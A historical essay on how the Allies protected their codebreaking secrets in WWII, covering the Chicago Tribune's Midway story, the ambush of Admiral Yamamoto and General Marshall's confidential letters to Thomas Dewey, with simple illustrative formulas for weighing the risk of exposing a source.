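Worried about Enigma, the Germans told some users to send secret material on cipher teleprinters instead. They trusted these machines, which enciphered and sent text automatically, but the Allies were reading one type, which Bletchley called Tunny. Late in the war, Bletchley was producing almost ten million letters of readable text a month from Tunny. The Germans distrusted another type, Sturgeon, after the Allies captured one in North Africa. According to Meyer, Sturgeon was much harder to break, and the Allies were not reading it.

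### Allied disguise or German error?

Disguising the use of Ultra helped the Allies most with ordinary incidents, such as a rerouted convoy or an attack that followed a reconnaissance flight, because these gave German officers little reason to start an inquiry. Without this cover, Dönitz would have had many more suspicious cases to put before the staff, perhaps too many to explain away.

Disguising the source of British intelligence helped less once an inquiry had begun, because the incidents that triggered inquiries often had poor cover or none. In the Cape Verde case, the investigators themselves came up with an explanation that did not involve a broken cipher. Thimbleby calls this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. He also warns against judging the investigators too harshly in hindsight, since they had several plausible explanations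 and did not know which was true.

The August 1943 warning that the Allies were reading Enigma came from someone said to work inside the US Navy Department, and it was substantially correct. The secret survived because the German naval staff did not believe the warning. Careless use of Ultra at sea had not prompted it, and reconnaissance flights or false direction-finding reports could not have countered it.

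## The Chicago Tribune's Midway story, 1942

The Allies could keep decrypts out of their orders and radio messages, but they had less control over their own newspapers. On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* printed an article headed "Navy Had Word of Jap Plan to Strike at Sea". It listed the Japanese warships by group and claimed that American naval officers had known about them before the battle.

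They had known because US codebreakers were reading JN-25. According to Safford's *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (2020), decrypts revealed in early May that Japan would make its main attack on Midway and the Hawaiian Islands, with a feint at Dutch Harbor in Alaska. On 31 May Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, sent a secret dispatch that described the Japanese force and named its four main aircraft carriers. The historian John Prados (2017), who edited the records of the case for publication, traces the dispatch to the navy's codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor.

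### The dispatch aboard the *Barnett*

Stanley Johnston, a *Tribune* correspondent, had sailed on the carrier *Lexington* and helped rescue wounded sailors when it sank in the Battle of the Coral Sea in May. The transport *Barnett* took him and other survivors to California. He shared a cabin with officers from the *Lexington*, including its second-in-command, Commander Morton Seligman.

The *Barnett*'s crew did not normally decode messages addressed to other ships. According to the U.S. Navy's *CINCPAC Secret Dispatch* (1942), Seligman proposed that the *Lexington*'s communications officers take over the work. They then began decoding everything, including Nimitz's dispatch, which an officer carried around the ship in a folder. According to the U.S. Navy's *Conversation of Mr. Stanley Johnston with respect to Newspaper Article* (1942), investigators counted eight people who had read it,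 one more than the captain's orders allowed.

None of these readers needed the dispatch, because the *Barnett* was bound for San Diego and had no part in the battle. The gain from showing it to them was zero, so under the rule G > Δp × V even a very small risk was too much.

The officers disagreed about how Johnston had learned the contents of the dispatch. One told the FBI that Seligman had read it aloud with Johnston in the room. Another remembered seeing notes that listed the Japanese ships. Seligman denied reading the dispatch aloud but would not deny making notes.

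On 8 June, Johnston went to the Navy Department in Washington to explain himself. He first told a group of admirals that he had put the list together from conversations on board and from *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a standard reference book. That afternoon he admitted to Admiral Willson, Admiral King's chief of staff, that he had lied. He now said he had copied the names from a sheet of scrap paper he had found on his desk aboard the *Barnett*.

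### How the story missed the censors

Johnston was in Chicago writing about the Coral Sea when Nimitz announced the victory at Midway. Johnston told the managing editor, Loy Maloney, that he had a list of the Japanese fleet. Maloney ran the story with a Washington dateline, though Johnston had written his part in Chicago, and attributed the information to naval intelligence. Maloney made up the attribution, but it was close to the truth about where Nimitz got his information.

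American newspapers followed a Code of Wartime Practices that restricted what they printed about American and Allied forces. It restricted news of enemy ships only in or near American waters, and the censor later conceded that the article had not violated the code because Midway was far enough away. The navy relied on a separate agreement, in which each correspondent promised to submit his articles for approval. Johnston had joined the *Lexington* in a hurry, before the instruction to enforce this agreement reached Hawaii, and the navy had only his spoken assurances.

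Johnston said he had assumed that Maloney would send the article to the navy. Maloney decided that the censorship code did not require it, and the paper's Washington bureau agreed. The historian Elliot Carlson, interviewed in Rosenberg-Douglas (2017), in *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code*, suspects that the editors held the article back from the censors because it was about midnight and they knew the censors could not answer before the deadline and would probably block the whole article.

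Three other newspapers, in New York, Washington and San Francisco, also printed the details, according to *Newspaper Story Carried in Chicago and Other Papers* (1942). William Mitchell, a former attorney general whom the government had appointed to handle the case, soon proposed closing the gap in the code. Mitchell thought the *Tribune* would never have dared to publish the article without the navy's approval if the rules had been clear.

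### What the list gave away

Navy officers quickly established that Johnston's list came from the dispatch. The list had the same ships in the same order, under the same group names, with the same punctuation and mistakes. According to HistoryNet, the intelligence officer Arthur McCollum also noticed that the misspelled names had been corrected in the navy's copies in Washington, so whoever supplied the list must have seen an uncorrected copy elsewhere.

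The Japanese could not make this comparison because they did not have the dispatch. But they knew which ships they had sent to Midway, so they could see how accurate the list was. They could also learn from Nimitz's public statements that he had expected the attack. The *Tribune* added details of the fleet, which were harder to explain without codebreaking.

Johnston later told a grand jury that someone who knew the Japanese navy could have worked out most of these details (transcript, *In re Investigation of Chicago Tribune*, 1942).

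| Detail in the list | Johnston's explanation |
|---|---|
| Four named carriers in the striking force | Japan had only five suitable carriers left, so he chose the four biggest |
| Battleships of the *Kirishima* class | Navies use their older battleships to bombard land targets |
| Two cruisers of the *Tone* class | Japan had built them to carry scouting seaplanes |
| Separate striking, support and occupation forces | Any admiral keeps slow troop transports away from his fast warships |
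| A few obscure ships | He copied names he could not spell from the scrap of paper |

Some of this reasoning was sound. Johnston wrongly believed that the Americans had sunk two of Japan's largest carriers at the Coral Sea, but neither ship was at Midway, so his method would still have produced the right four names. Prados argues that the carriers' names could only have come from Japanese messages. But an expert might have guessed the names, though he could hardly have guessed the make-up of all three groups.

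Johnston also had an innocent explanation for how the navy knew the Japanese were coming. American submarines watched Japanese harbours and shipping lanes and reported what they saw by radio. A Japanese officer might have accepted this as the reason for the American ambush, but it would not have explained how a submarine captain could know which ships belonged to the support force and which to the occupation force.

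### Why a trial was dangerous

The article infuriated the government. President Roosevelt wanted Marines to occupy the *Tribune*'s headquarters, according to the History News Network. Navy Secretary Frank Knox wanted a prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917.

Several parts of the act required proof that the accused meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe this would happen. Mitchell (1942), in *Newspaper Article of June 7 about Naval Engagement near Midway*, doubted that a jury would see why a list of enemy ships was harmful after the battle. The harm was that the Japanese might ask how the Americans had obtained the list. Prosecutors would have to explain this in court, he wrote, "at the cost of further advertising our success in breaking the Japanese code".

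Mitchell preferred a part of the act that covered passing a secret document or note to someone not entitled to it. This part did not require proof of intent, but he still could not count on winning without revealing something about Nimitz's source. It also created a new problem, because the government could not prove that Maloney knew Johnston's information came from a document.

The decision to hold a trial can also be put in terms of the rule. A conviction might deter other newspapers, but it could not undo the risk that the *Tribune* had already taken. Let q be the chance that the Japanese had already realised their code was broken, and r the chance that a trial would alert them if they had not. The added chance of discovery is then

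Δp = (1 − q) × r

The less damage the article had done, the more a trial could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial had a 10 per cent chance of losing the source if the article had not already done so. If there was a 20 per cent chance that the article had already lost it, a trial would add 8 percentage points to the risk, but if that chance was 90 per cent, a trial would add only 1. Mitchell had heard by 18 June that the Japanese had not yet changed their code, which was good news for the navy but made a trial more dangerous.

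In July, Mitchell advised against prosecution. Besides the legal problems, he feared that a trial might reveal something about American codes, and that jurors might blame the navy for handling its messages carelessly. Wendell Berge, an assistant attorney general, agreed on 27 July. He thought the public would never understand a case that needed technical explanation. Knox still wanted to go ahead, and on 7 August Attorney General Francis Biddle told the press that a grand jury in Chicago would hear the evidence. (A grand jury meets in private and decides whether to bring charges.)

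### What the grand jury heard

The jurors heard testimony from about thirteen witnesses. Seligman at first denied any specific knowledge of Nimitz's dispatch, but Mitchell had a copy with Seligman's initials on it. Seligman then acknowledged that he might have made notes about its contents.

Johnston appeared voluntarily on 18 August and signed a waiver of immunity. He told the jurors that he had copied a few ships' names from the scrap of paper, on which somebody had drawn what looked like aircraft diving on the *Lexington*. He said he had not thought it could be secret, because nobody would leave a secret signal lying about to be doodled on. In June he had given the navy a more damaging account, saying that the paper listed the ships under the headings of the three forces and that he had copied the names from it. The jurors asked him no questions.

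Johnston also said he had done nothing with intent to harm the navy. He told them he had hoped to join it, and that his twenty-year-old son was away in the war, serving with the Australian army. He said an indictment would ruin him even if a court later cleared him.

Navy codebreakers were supposed to testify on the fifth day about the harm the article could do, according to Carlson, but Admiral King refused to let them go to Chicago. In *Stanley Claude Johnston* (1942), FBI agents reported that naval authorities in Honolulu had also refused to say, even privately, whether they knew anything about the Japanese code.

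The jurors therefore never learned that Nimitz's list came from Japanese messages. They had heard that a reporter used secret information, but not why this mattered, and they had heard how loosely the navy had treated it. They refused to indict anyone. Time's *The Press* describes the *Tribune*'s staff standing to cheer when Johnston walked into the newsroom.

King's refusal made sense under the rule. He later accepted more risk to sink refuelling U-boats, but convicting a newspaper editor could do little for the war. But he decided very late. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Midway Story Never Ends* (2007), King himself had pressed Knox to seek a prosecution. If he had decided to withhold the codebreakers before Biddle spoke to the press, the government could have avoided much of the publicity.

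The testimony stayed sealed for 74 years. Carlson, the National Security Archive and several other organisations sued for its release, and a federal judge ruled for them in June 2015. Courthouse News reports that he found the government had not identified any specific way releasing the transcripts would threaten national security. The government appealed, arguing that courts had no power to open grand jury records for historical interest. It lost two to one in September 2016, and the court unsealed the records that December.

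### Elmer Holland's speech

Some of the *Tribune*'s critics revealed more than the *Tribune* had. The article did not mention codes or secret messages, but Walter Winchell, a gossip columnist and naval reserve officer, told his audience that the paper had credited the victory at Midway to the navy's decoding of Japanese messages.

On 31 August Representative Elmer Holland, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, attacked the *Tribune* and its sister papers in a House speech (Congressional Record, 1942). He said the article had revealed to the Japanese high command that the US Navy had broken its secret code, and that Japan had changed the code three days later. He also suggested that the government had let the case fail because a trial would have revealed how the navy got the code.

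Holland wanted to show that the *Tribune* had helped the enemy, but he stated outright what a Japanese reader of the article would have had to infer. The Associated Press carried his claim across the country, and the Washington Star printed it the next day in *Holland Reiterates Attack on Tribune, Patterson Papers* (1942). By 3 September it had reached New Zealand, in the Dominion's *Enemy's Lost Code* (1942). Another congressman challenged Holland to give up his immunity and go to court with his evidence that the *Tribune*'s publisher was a friend of Hitler, but nobody in the printed exchange asked him how he knew about the code.

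### Did Japan change its code because of the story?

The Japanese navy did change JN-25 that summer, but not when Holland said it had.

| Date in 1942 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Japan brings new JN-25 books into use, according to most histories of Midway |
| 7 June | The *Tribune* publishes its story |
| 10 June | Japan changes the code, according to Holland |
| 18 June | Mitchell writes that he has heard of no change yet |
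| 7 August | Biddle announces the grand jury, and American troops land on Guadalcanal |
| 15 August | Japan changes its main fleet code |
| 31 August | Holland makes his speech |

Holland gave no source for his date. Mitchell was repeating hearsay too, but he was working with the navy on the case and had a professional reason to ask. Holland may have heard a garbled account of the May change, which came before the story.

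The change on 15 August is more likely to have resulted from the Tribune's story. It came ten weeks after the article and eight days after Biddle had put the case back in the news. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the codebreakers at Pearl Harbor believed the damage had been done. Holland's speech came too late to have caused the change.

But such changes were routine. *Breaking of JN-25* (Oleson, 2021) lists changes in 1941 that came about four months apart on average. At that rate, the chance that one would fall within ten weeks of any given date is better than even, so the timing alone proves very little. August was fairly soon after the May change, but in 1941 the navy had replaced an additive book after only about two months. The landing on Guadalcanal also gave the navy another reason to make a change, since the Americans might have captured codebooks there.

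Carlson argues that Japanese naval leaders never realised their JN-25 code was broken. If they had, he reasons, they would have replaced it with a completely different system, but they kept issuing new versions of it until the end of the war. The Star's *QuickCheck* (2023) quotes him as saying that "they never heard of the article".

His argument is strong evidence that the Japanese navy did not conclude that JN-25 had been broken, but weaker evidence that nobody there became suspicious. When the German navy had doubts about Enigma, it changed the settings but kept the machine. A worried Japanese officer might likewise have asked for new books a few weeks early.

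The FBI investigated whether Japanese diplomats could have taken the news home when they sailed from New York on 18 June in an exchange of officials. The embassy staff had been allowed only the *New York Times*, which had not printed the *Tribune*'s reports, and the consular staff from Hawaii had seen no newspapers. But the FBI admitted that some of the roughly 500 other Japanese had been free and could have read whatever they liked. Its inquiry also could not cover copies that reached Japan through neutral countries, or the publicity in August.

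Only Japanese records could show why the navy changed its code books on 15 August, but Japanese officials burned many of their wartime files at the surrender. The Americans recovered from the change. Carlson says they usually needed a few weeks to work out each new version, and by April 1943 they could read enough to learn the travel plans of Admiral Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Midway.

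## Decrypts in the Pacific and the killing of Admiral Yamamoto

In the Pacific, the US Navy regularly used decrypts to guide its submarines towards Japanese ships. In April 1943, it also used one to kill Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese Combined Fleet. The Japanese expected to lose freighters to submarines, but it was much harder for them to explain how American fighters had intercepted their most famous admiral some 400 miles from base.

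### Messages to the submarines

Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines from February 1943. In *Communication Intelligence against the Japanese in World War II* (1947), he wrote that his operations officer could see all the decrypts and had a private telephone line to the intelligence centre at Pearl Harbor. Headquarters could often tell a submarine where a convoy would be, what ships were in it, and its exact course and speed. It sent this information in codes that only submarines carried, so that American surface ships could not tell what kind of information it was.

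Headquarters also disguised the wording of its messages to submarines. According to USCIB, the messages contained American slang to avert suspicion about the source, and only one or two officers on each submarine could see them. *Strangling the Empire* (Oleson, 2024) says that the messages began with the word "ULTRA", that the communications officer decrypted them, and that only the captain and his second-in-command could read them.

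The label was an odd choice for a disguised message, since it told the officers the information was special. Some also heard Ultra information about Japanese shipping in briefings before a patrol, so they may well have guessed the source. But other members of the crew, if captured, could tell the Japanese only that the captain had received a message and changed course.

Lockwood thought that decrypts led his submarines to about half of the merchant ships they sank. He could not check this, because regulations required the crews to destroy the messages. He also had a reason to estimate high, since he was urging the navy not to cut back its codebreaking in peacetime. But even a quarter would have been a great many ships, since Oleson counts 335 merchant ships sunk by American submarines in 1943 alone.

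The Japanese could explain these losses without suspecting their codes. They knew that submarines hunted along the shipping lanes, but could not see how many were there. In early 1945, a prisoner told the Americans of a common saying in Singapore that you could walk from there to Japan on American periscopes. The number of submarines had grown from 47 in February 1943 to more than 100 by June 1944, but Lockwood attributed the saying to decrypts, which his submarines repeatedly used to find ships. Captains attacked a convoy in the same way whether they had found it by luck or had been waiting for it, so the Japanese could not tell which sinkings had followed a decrypt.

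Many small successes can still add up to strong evidence that a code has been broken. Lockwood recalled that sinkings rose and fell almost exactly with the volume of decrypts, which dropped when the Japanese changed a code. A Japanese officer who compared shipping losses with the dates of code changes might have noticed that ships were safer just after a change. In April 1944, the Japanese responded to their losses by moving convoys closer to shore, where shallow water made attacks more dangerous for submarines. The Americans kept reading the messages about the convoys' routes.

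### Yamamoto's itinerary

On 13 April 1943, the headquarters of Japan's Eighth Fleet radioed Admiral Yamamoto's schedule to bases around the southern end of Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. According to the translation in *Magic and Lightning* (Grant, 2006), Yamamoto would leave Rabaul at 6 a.m. on 18 April, in a bomber escorted by six fighters, and land at 8 a.m. on the small island of Ballale. The message also specified what the officers meeting him should wear.

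According to HistoryNet, Yamamoto's staff had wanted the schedule delivered by hand, but Eighth Fleet headquarters trusted JN-25 enough to send it by radio. One of the commanders who received it was furious that anyone had sent such a detailed message so close to the front. According to Cox (2018) in *Operation Vengeance*, the naval staff officer who had the message sent worried about the wrong code. He suspected that the enemy was reading the army's communications, ordered that the message not go through army channels, and was mortified to learn that it had gone that way too. Cox, the director of the US Navy's history office, knows of no evidence that the Americans decoded the army version.

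The Japanese had changed parts of JN-25 on 1 April, so the first American decrypt had many gaps. The codebreakers needed another 18 hours to produce a fuller version. Even then, they seem to have wrongly identified Yamamoto's first stop as Ballale, when it was apparently Buin, on Bougainville itself.

### Who decided to attack?

Commander Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, took the translation to Admiral Nimitz. Layton had known Yamamoto personally. He advised that no other Japanese admiral had Yamamoto's stature, experience or charisma, and that his death would badly damage the morale of a navy that had already lost at Midway and Guadalcanal.

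Nimitz knew that an ambush might lead the Japanese to suspect that their code had been broken, but thought the target was worth the risk. He told Admiral William Halsey, the commander in the South Pacific, that he would take responsibility and asked him to make the operation "appear fortuitous".

Some accounts trace the order to President Roosevelt or Navy Secretary Knox. According to Cox, Roosevelt was away from Washington and no document shows that he was involved. Some people remembered a message from Knox to Nimitz, but nobody has found it, and Layton believed that Nimitz had decided alone. Someone in Washington may still have considered the question, because the deputy director of naval intelligence received orders to write a memo on precedents for killing enemy commanders. It is not known who wanted it. Arvanitakis, in *Killing a Peacock*, calls the operation the first known case of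 the US military singling out a commander to kill.

### The interception

Only the army's P-38 fighters had enough range for the mission, and even they needed extra-large fuel tanks, which the Americans flew in from New Guinea just in time. To avoid Japanese radar, the pilots flew a roundabout route about 30 feet above the sea. Grant puts the outward flight at 494 miles, and Cox at about 600.

Major John Mitchell, who led the mission, calculated that he would meet Yamamoto at 9.34 Guadalcanal time, which was two hours ahead of the Tokyo time used in the Japanese schedule. He planned to intercept him about 40 miles short of Ballale. According to Grant, the Americans would have missed Yamamoto if they had waited at Ballale.

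The P-38s took off at 7.10. A burst tyre and a mechanical fault reduced the force from eighteen aircraft to sixteen, which met the Japanese almost exactly on time. The Americans shot down both bombers. Yamamoto's crashed in the jungle. The other, carrying his chief of staff, crashed in the sea, and he survived. One American pilot did not return.

### The coastwatcher story

Nimitz and Layton had prepared a cover story that the warning came from Australian coastwatchers, observers who hid behind Japanese lines and reported by radio. The pilots heard this story too, but Cox says they soon worked out that the information came from intercepted messages.

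The timing did not fit the cover story well. The fighters needed nearly two and a half hours to reach Bougainville, while Yamamoto's whole flight was supposed to take two. They had to take off before he did, so a coastwatcher who saw him board his aircraft could not have warned them in time. The Japanese did not know which route the fighters had taken, but even a direct flight would have left very little time to receive a report, plan an attack and fit the extra tanks, so a coastwatcher would have needed to know the schedule beforehand.

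The Americans also sent P-38s back to Ballale several times over the following weeks, so that the ambush would look like part of a regular patrol. The effect on Japanese suspicions can be put in a formula. Let s be an officer's initial suspicion that the enemy is reading his code. Let a be the chance of the incident if the enemy is reading it, and b the chance if he is not. After the incident, the officer's suspicion should be

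s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

In the table below, all the numbers are invented, with s at 5 per cent and a at 50 per cent.

| Incident | Chance without codebreaking (b) | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A submarine attacks a freighter on a busy shipping lane | 20% | 12% |
| Fighters meet the admiral in an area they often patrol | 10% | 21% |
| Fighters meet the admiral in an area they never patrol | 0.2% | 93% |

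The later flights could make a big difference if the Japanese believed that P-38s patrolled the area anyway. But an officer could have checked the reports from before 18 April to see whether P-38s usually came that far.

### Loose talk and the press

On the way back to Guadalcanal, Captain Thomas Lanphier, one of the pilots, radioed in plain English that his victim would not be "dictating any peace terms in the White House". Japanese propaganda had claimed that Yamamoto boasted he would do this, so anyone listening could guess whom Lanphier meant. According to HistoryNet, the Japanese monitored these frequencies. After landing, Lanphier announced to a crowd that he had shot down Yamamoto. The details of the mission soon became common knowledge on the island and later reached Washington cocktail parties. One citizen was so worried by the gossip that he telephoned General Marshall.

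Lanphier and another pilot, Rex Barber, then discussed the mission with J. Norman Lodge, an Associated Press reporter, while on leave in New Zealand. Lodge wrote that American intelligence had "trailed Yamamoto for five days", and quoted a general as saying the Americans had known his itinerary. The story did not mention codes, but Japan had not yet announced Yamamoto's death, and no coastwatcher could plausibly have followed him for five days.

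Lodge submitted his story to military censors on 11 May, unlike the *Chicago Tribune*, which had printed its Midway story the year before without asking the navy. The censors stopped Lodge's story, and Nimitz had it and Lodge's notes locked in a safe. Halsey swore at the pilots, threatened them with a court martial, and reduced the medals he had recommended for them.

Japan announced on 21 May that Yamamoto had died in combat aboard a warplane. American officials pretended to know nothing about it, and the Office of War Information told reporters that he had probably died in a passenger plane crash between Bangkok and Singapore. *Time* undermined this pretence in its issue of 31 May. It said in one article that the United States would have a new hero when the man who killed Yamamoto could be named. In another, it described Lanphier shooting down a bomber and wondering whether he had hit "some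 Jap bigwig".

Marshall wanted to make an example of the next officer caught talking about the mission. That officer was Major General Alexander Patch, who had discussed it at the Washington Press Club and said he had not realised it was still secret. Marshall was furious but did nothing, because punishing a general would have drawn more attention to the story.

### How the Japanese explained the loss

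The Japanese knew that American fighters had shot Yamamoto down, because an army search party found his body in the jungle and survivors of the second bomber could describe the attack. Otis Cary, an American officer who questioned Japanese naval officers after the war, found that they had suspected an ambush but "never seemed to have considered seriously that we might be breaking their secret codes". Cary's evidence does not cover what investigators did, and HistoryNet and Cox do not describe a formal Japanese inquiry like the ones Dönitz prompted in Germany.

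The historian Donald Davis, quoted by HistoryNet, blames arrogance, arguing that the Japanese did not believe Westerners could understand their language, especially in code. This may be part of the answer, but German officers made a similar mistake about Enigma without relying on the difficulty of German. The Japanese had also changed parts of JN-25 less than two weeks before sending the itinerary, and might have thought that the enemy could not have broken the new version so quickly. At least one officer also distrusted the army's communications and could have blamed them for the leak.

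The Japanese navy kept using JN-25. Layton later wrote that new codebooks and additives caused temporary setbacks, but that the Americans never lost the ability to read the main system for a sustained period.

### Was Yamamoto worth the risk?

Cox thinks the death damaged the Japanese navy's morale much as Layton had predicted. It is harder to show that the navy fought worse as a result. Yamamoto had planned the attack on Midway, which ended in disaster. Two days before his death, he also called off an air offensive because he believed his pilots' inflated claims of success. By Cox's count, Japan had lost about 55 aircraft in the offensive and the Americans about 25. A less gifted successor might not have done much worse.

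Some American intelligence officials thought that killing Yamamoto was a serious blunder. He had opposed war with the United States and doubted that Japan could win a long one. They argued that, as a national hero who stood high with the emperor, he might have persuaded the emperor to make peace earlier. This is speculation, and Yamamoto had not been able to prevent the war. *Operations Against Enemy Leaders* (Hosmer, 2001), a study for the research institute RAND, found that direct attacks on enemy leaders have generally done little to coerce or deter an enemy. Nimitz had the more limited aim of depriving the Japanese navy of its best commander.

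That same month, the British Admiral Pound urged the Americans not to endanger Ultra by hunting refuelling U-boats. His argument also applied to the attack on Yamamoto, and the British had an interest in JN-25 because they had helped to break it. But Cox, Grant and HistoryNet mention no British protest about the attack, and the British would have had little time to object beforehand.

The rule G > Δp × V allows a rough estimate of what the Americans risked with the ambush. If Lockwood was right, decrypts accounted for about 14 of the 28 merchant ships that American submarines sank in an average month of 1943. Suppose the ambush had a 10 per cent chance of causing the Japanese to replace all their codes, including those for merchant shipping, and that the Americans would have needed six months to recover. The expected loss is then about 8 sinkings. If the Americans had never recovered, it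 would have been about 39 over the 28 months until Japan surrendered. Both figures leave out the value of decrypts in naval battles. In the spring of 1944, for example, decrypts revealed that the Japanese fleet was gathering off Borneo, before its defeat in the Battle of the Philippine Sea.

Nimitz could reasonably have thought that Yamamoto was worth 8 merchant ships, and perhaps even 39. But 10 per cent may have been too low an estimate of the risk of exposing the secret, because so many people knew about the operation. A submarine could attack a convoy after two or three officers had seen a message, whereas the attack on Yamamoto needed eighteen pilots, who guessed the source of the information and returned to a crowded base with a story they would want to tell.

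## The Dewey letters, the Pearl Harbor inquiries and the end of secrecy

In 1944 President Roosevelt ran for a fourth term against Thomas Dewey, the Republican governor of New York. Many Republicans blamed the administration for the disaster at Pearl Harbor, and some accused Roosevelt of deliberately letting it happen. By September, Dewey had learned that American codebreakers had been reading Japanese messages before the attack. Voters could fairly ask why a government with that advantage had let Japan surprise its fleet. But the Americans were still reading some of the same ciphers, so Dewey could not raise the question publicly without alerting Japan.

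*Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* states that nobody knows how Dewey found out. According to a memo by Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Memo reveals how much FDR 'hated' foe Thomas Dewey*, General Marshall suspected someone in the armed services. Forest Harness, a Republican congressman, had already made a speech from which Marshall thought the Japanese would learn that the Americans were reading their codes, though he thought the American public would probably miss the point.

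### The first letter

On 21 September Marshall sent Admiral King the draft of a letter to Dewey. In his covering note, which NSA (2015) released along with several drafts, he called the matter "loaded with dynamite". He wrote that he hated to put Dewey on the spot but saw no other way to avoid a possible catastrophe. He also considered secretly briefing Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House, without telling him that Dewey had the same facts. One early draft seems to have asked Dewey to use his influence over a congressional investigation of Pearl Harbor, but Marshall left this out of the letter he sent.

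Colonel Carter Clarke of army intelligence, travelling in civilian clothes, delivered the letter to Dewey on 26 September in Tulsa, Oklahoma, where Dewey was campaigning. According to Time's *Briefing the Outs*, Clarke refused to tell Dewey's press secretary who had sent him, but agreed to write the name on paper and seal it in an envelope for Dewey. Clarke described the deliveries in *Statement for Record of Participation of Brig. Gen Carter W. Clarke* (1983).

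Marshall's letter began by asking Dewey to promise to tell nobody what it contained, or else to stop reading and hand it back. Dewey stopped reading, but HistoryNet reports that he had already noticed the word "cryptograph" further down the page. He told Clarke that if the letter merely said that the Americans had been reading Japanese codes before Pearl Harbor, and that at least two were still in use, he knew that already. He did not want to promise silence about facts he had learned elsewhere. He also found it hard to believe that Marshall would approach an opposition candidate on his own. He was sure that Roosevelt was behind the letter, and said that Roosevelt ought to be impeached.

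Dewey had good reason to refuse these terms. If he had accepted them, Marshall could have silenced him about Pearl Harbor by telling him what Dewey already knew.

### The second letter

Clarke brought the letter back to Washington, and Marshall marked several changes on it in pen. The new version was dated 27 September.

| | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| What Dewey had to keep secret | Everything in it | Only what he did not already know and did not later learn from another source |
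| Who knew about it | Nobody except King | King, seven officers responsible for the security of communications, and Marshall's secretary, but neither Roosevelt nor the secretary of war |
| The British | No mention | A warning that disclosure would embarrass them over their own most secret sources |
| The Pearl Harbor inquiries | A complaint that Marshall had to bring General Gerow home to testify while the Germans were attacking his troops | No mention |

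The second list of people who knew is longer than the first, so Marshall's original assurance had not been accurate.

Clarke delivered the second letter in Albany on 28 September. Elliott Bell, New York's superintendent of banks and an adviser to Dewey, demanded to read it too, and Dewey telephoned Marshall for permission. Bell told Clarke he had first-hand information that naval officers in the Pacific knew the victory at Midway had depended on intercepted messages. Evidently, people without official access to the secret were already discussing it.

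Marshall then told Dewey much more than Dewey already knew. The main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe was Baron Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who reported his talks with Hitler to Tokyo in ciphers that the Japanese had been using since before Pearl Harbor. In the Pacific, decrypts revealed the strength of Japanese garrisons, their remaining rations, and where American submarines should wait for convoys. Admiral Halsey's carriers were attacking shipping around Manila Bay that month, and had timed their raids by the movements of Japanese convoys. Without decrypts, Marshall added, the American fleet would almost certainly have been some 3,000 miles out of place when the Japanese attacked Midway.

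Writing the letter was a gamble, because Dewey could do more damage after reading it than before. Let p be the chance that he would speak out if Marshall did nothing, and D the damage he would then do. Let p′ and D′ be the same quantities once he had read the letter. Marshall should have sent it only if

p′ × D′ < p × D

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Dewey was 40 per cent likely to speak out if he received no letter, and that the letter doubled the damage he could do by speaking. The letter was then worth sending if it reduced the chance that he would speak out to below 20 per cent.

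To show how easily the Americans could lose a source, Marshall told Dewey that agents of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime spy agency, had secretly searched the Japanese embassy's offices in Portugal without Marshall's knowledge. The Japanese then changed their military attachés' code worldwide, he wrote, and more than a year later the Americans had still not broken the new one. Dewey had no way to check this story, and the historian Colin Burke, in *Papers and Documents on Codebreaking*, concludes from American archives that it was wrong. According to Burke, some of Marshall's advisers, including Clarke, knew the true story but did not correct it in 1944 or afterwards. He suggests that patriotism, dislike of the OSS and politics may all have played a part.

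### Why Dewey kept quiet

Dewey chose not to use the information at any point in the campaign. Under the terms of the second letter, he was still free to say what he had learned elsewhere, including the fact that Marshall most wanted to keep out of the newspapers.

HistoryNet attributes Dewey's silence to patriotism. The second letter also gave him reason to believe the danger was real, and Marshall had given his word that Roosevelt knew nothing about the letter. Dewey may have considered, too, that if he revealed the secret and the Japanese then changed their codes, Democrats could blame him for every ship lost afterwards.

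Marshall's assurance about Roosevelt soon stopped being true. By Hopkins's account, Marshall told him about the affair in late October, and HistoryNet says Hopkins told the president shortly before the election on 7 November, which Roosevelt won.

### Who could ask about 1941?

Marshall was protecting operations that saved American lives, but he also had a personal interest in Dewey's silence. He had been one of the few readers of Magic in 1941, so he would have had to answer some of Dewey's questions himself. After the war, King wrote that he had never understood how Roosevelt could dismiss Admiral Stark, the navy's chief in 1941, and keep Marshall. In his opinion, "one could not possibly be more suspect than the other" (quoted in Robarge, 2023, *The Soldier-Statesman in the Secret World*).

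In the letters, Marshall also defended the officials who had read Magic. He told Dewey that the Japanese diplomatic messages had made "no reference whatever to intentions toward Hawaii" until one that the Americans read only on 8 December. Yet two months before the attack, the army had translated the bomb plot message, which asked where warships lay in Pearl Harbor. Marshall could have replied that this message did not state any intentions, but Dewey could hardly dispute his account without seeing the messages.

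Marshall's fears for current operations were well founded, and he tried not to appear to be acting for Roosevelt, so he was not necessarily exaggerating the danger to protect himself. But voters in 1944 had to judge Roosevelt's record without important evidence about Pearl Harbor, which became public only after his death.

### The closed inquiries of 1944

The first official inquiry into Pearl Harbor, led by Supreme Court Justice Owen Roberts, had reported in January 1942. Marshall told Dewey that the government had removed every reference to Magic from the report, and that parts of it seemed incomplete as a result.

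In 1944 Congress required the army and the navy each to investigate the Pearl Harbor attack. An army board and a naval court of inquiry heard evidence in private and put their findings about Magic in secret supplements to their main reports. They could therefore consider the decrypts without revealing them to Japan, but the public could not judge whether their conclusions were fair.

Even official investigators had trouble getting witnesses to talk. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, sent an army lawyer, Henry Clausen, to follow up the board's work. Clausen realised that witnesses would have to discuss codebreaking and that army intelligence would not want them to. In an interview held by the George C. Marshall Foundation (2014), he recalls writing out an authorisation for Stimson to sign and taking it to General Bissell, the head of army intelligence. Bissell said he was inclined to contact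 Marshall, but Clausen advised him not to.

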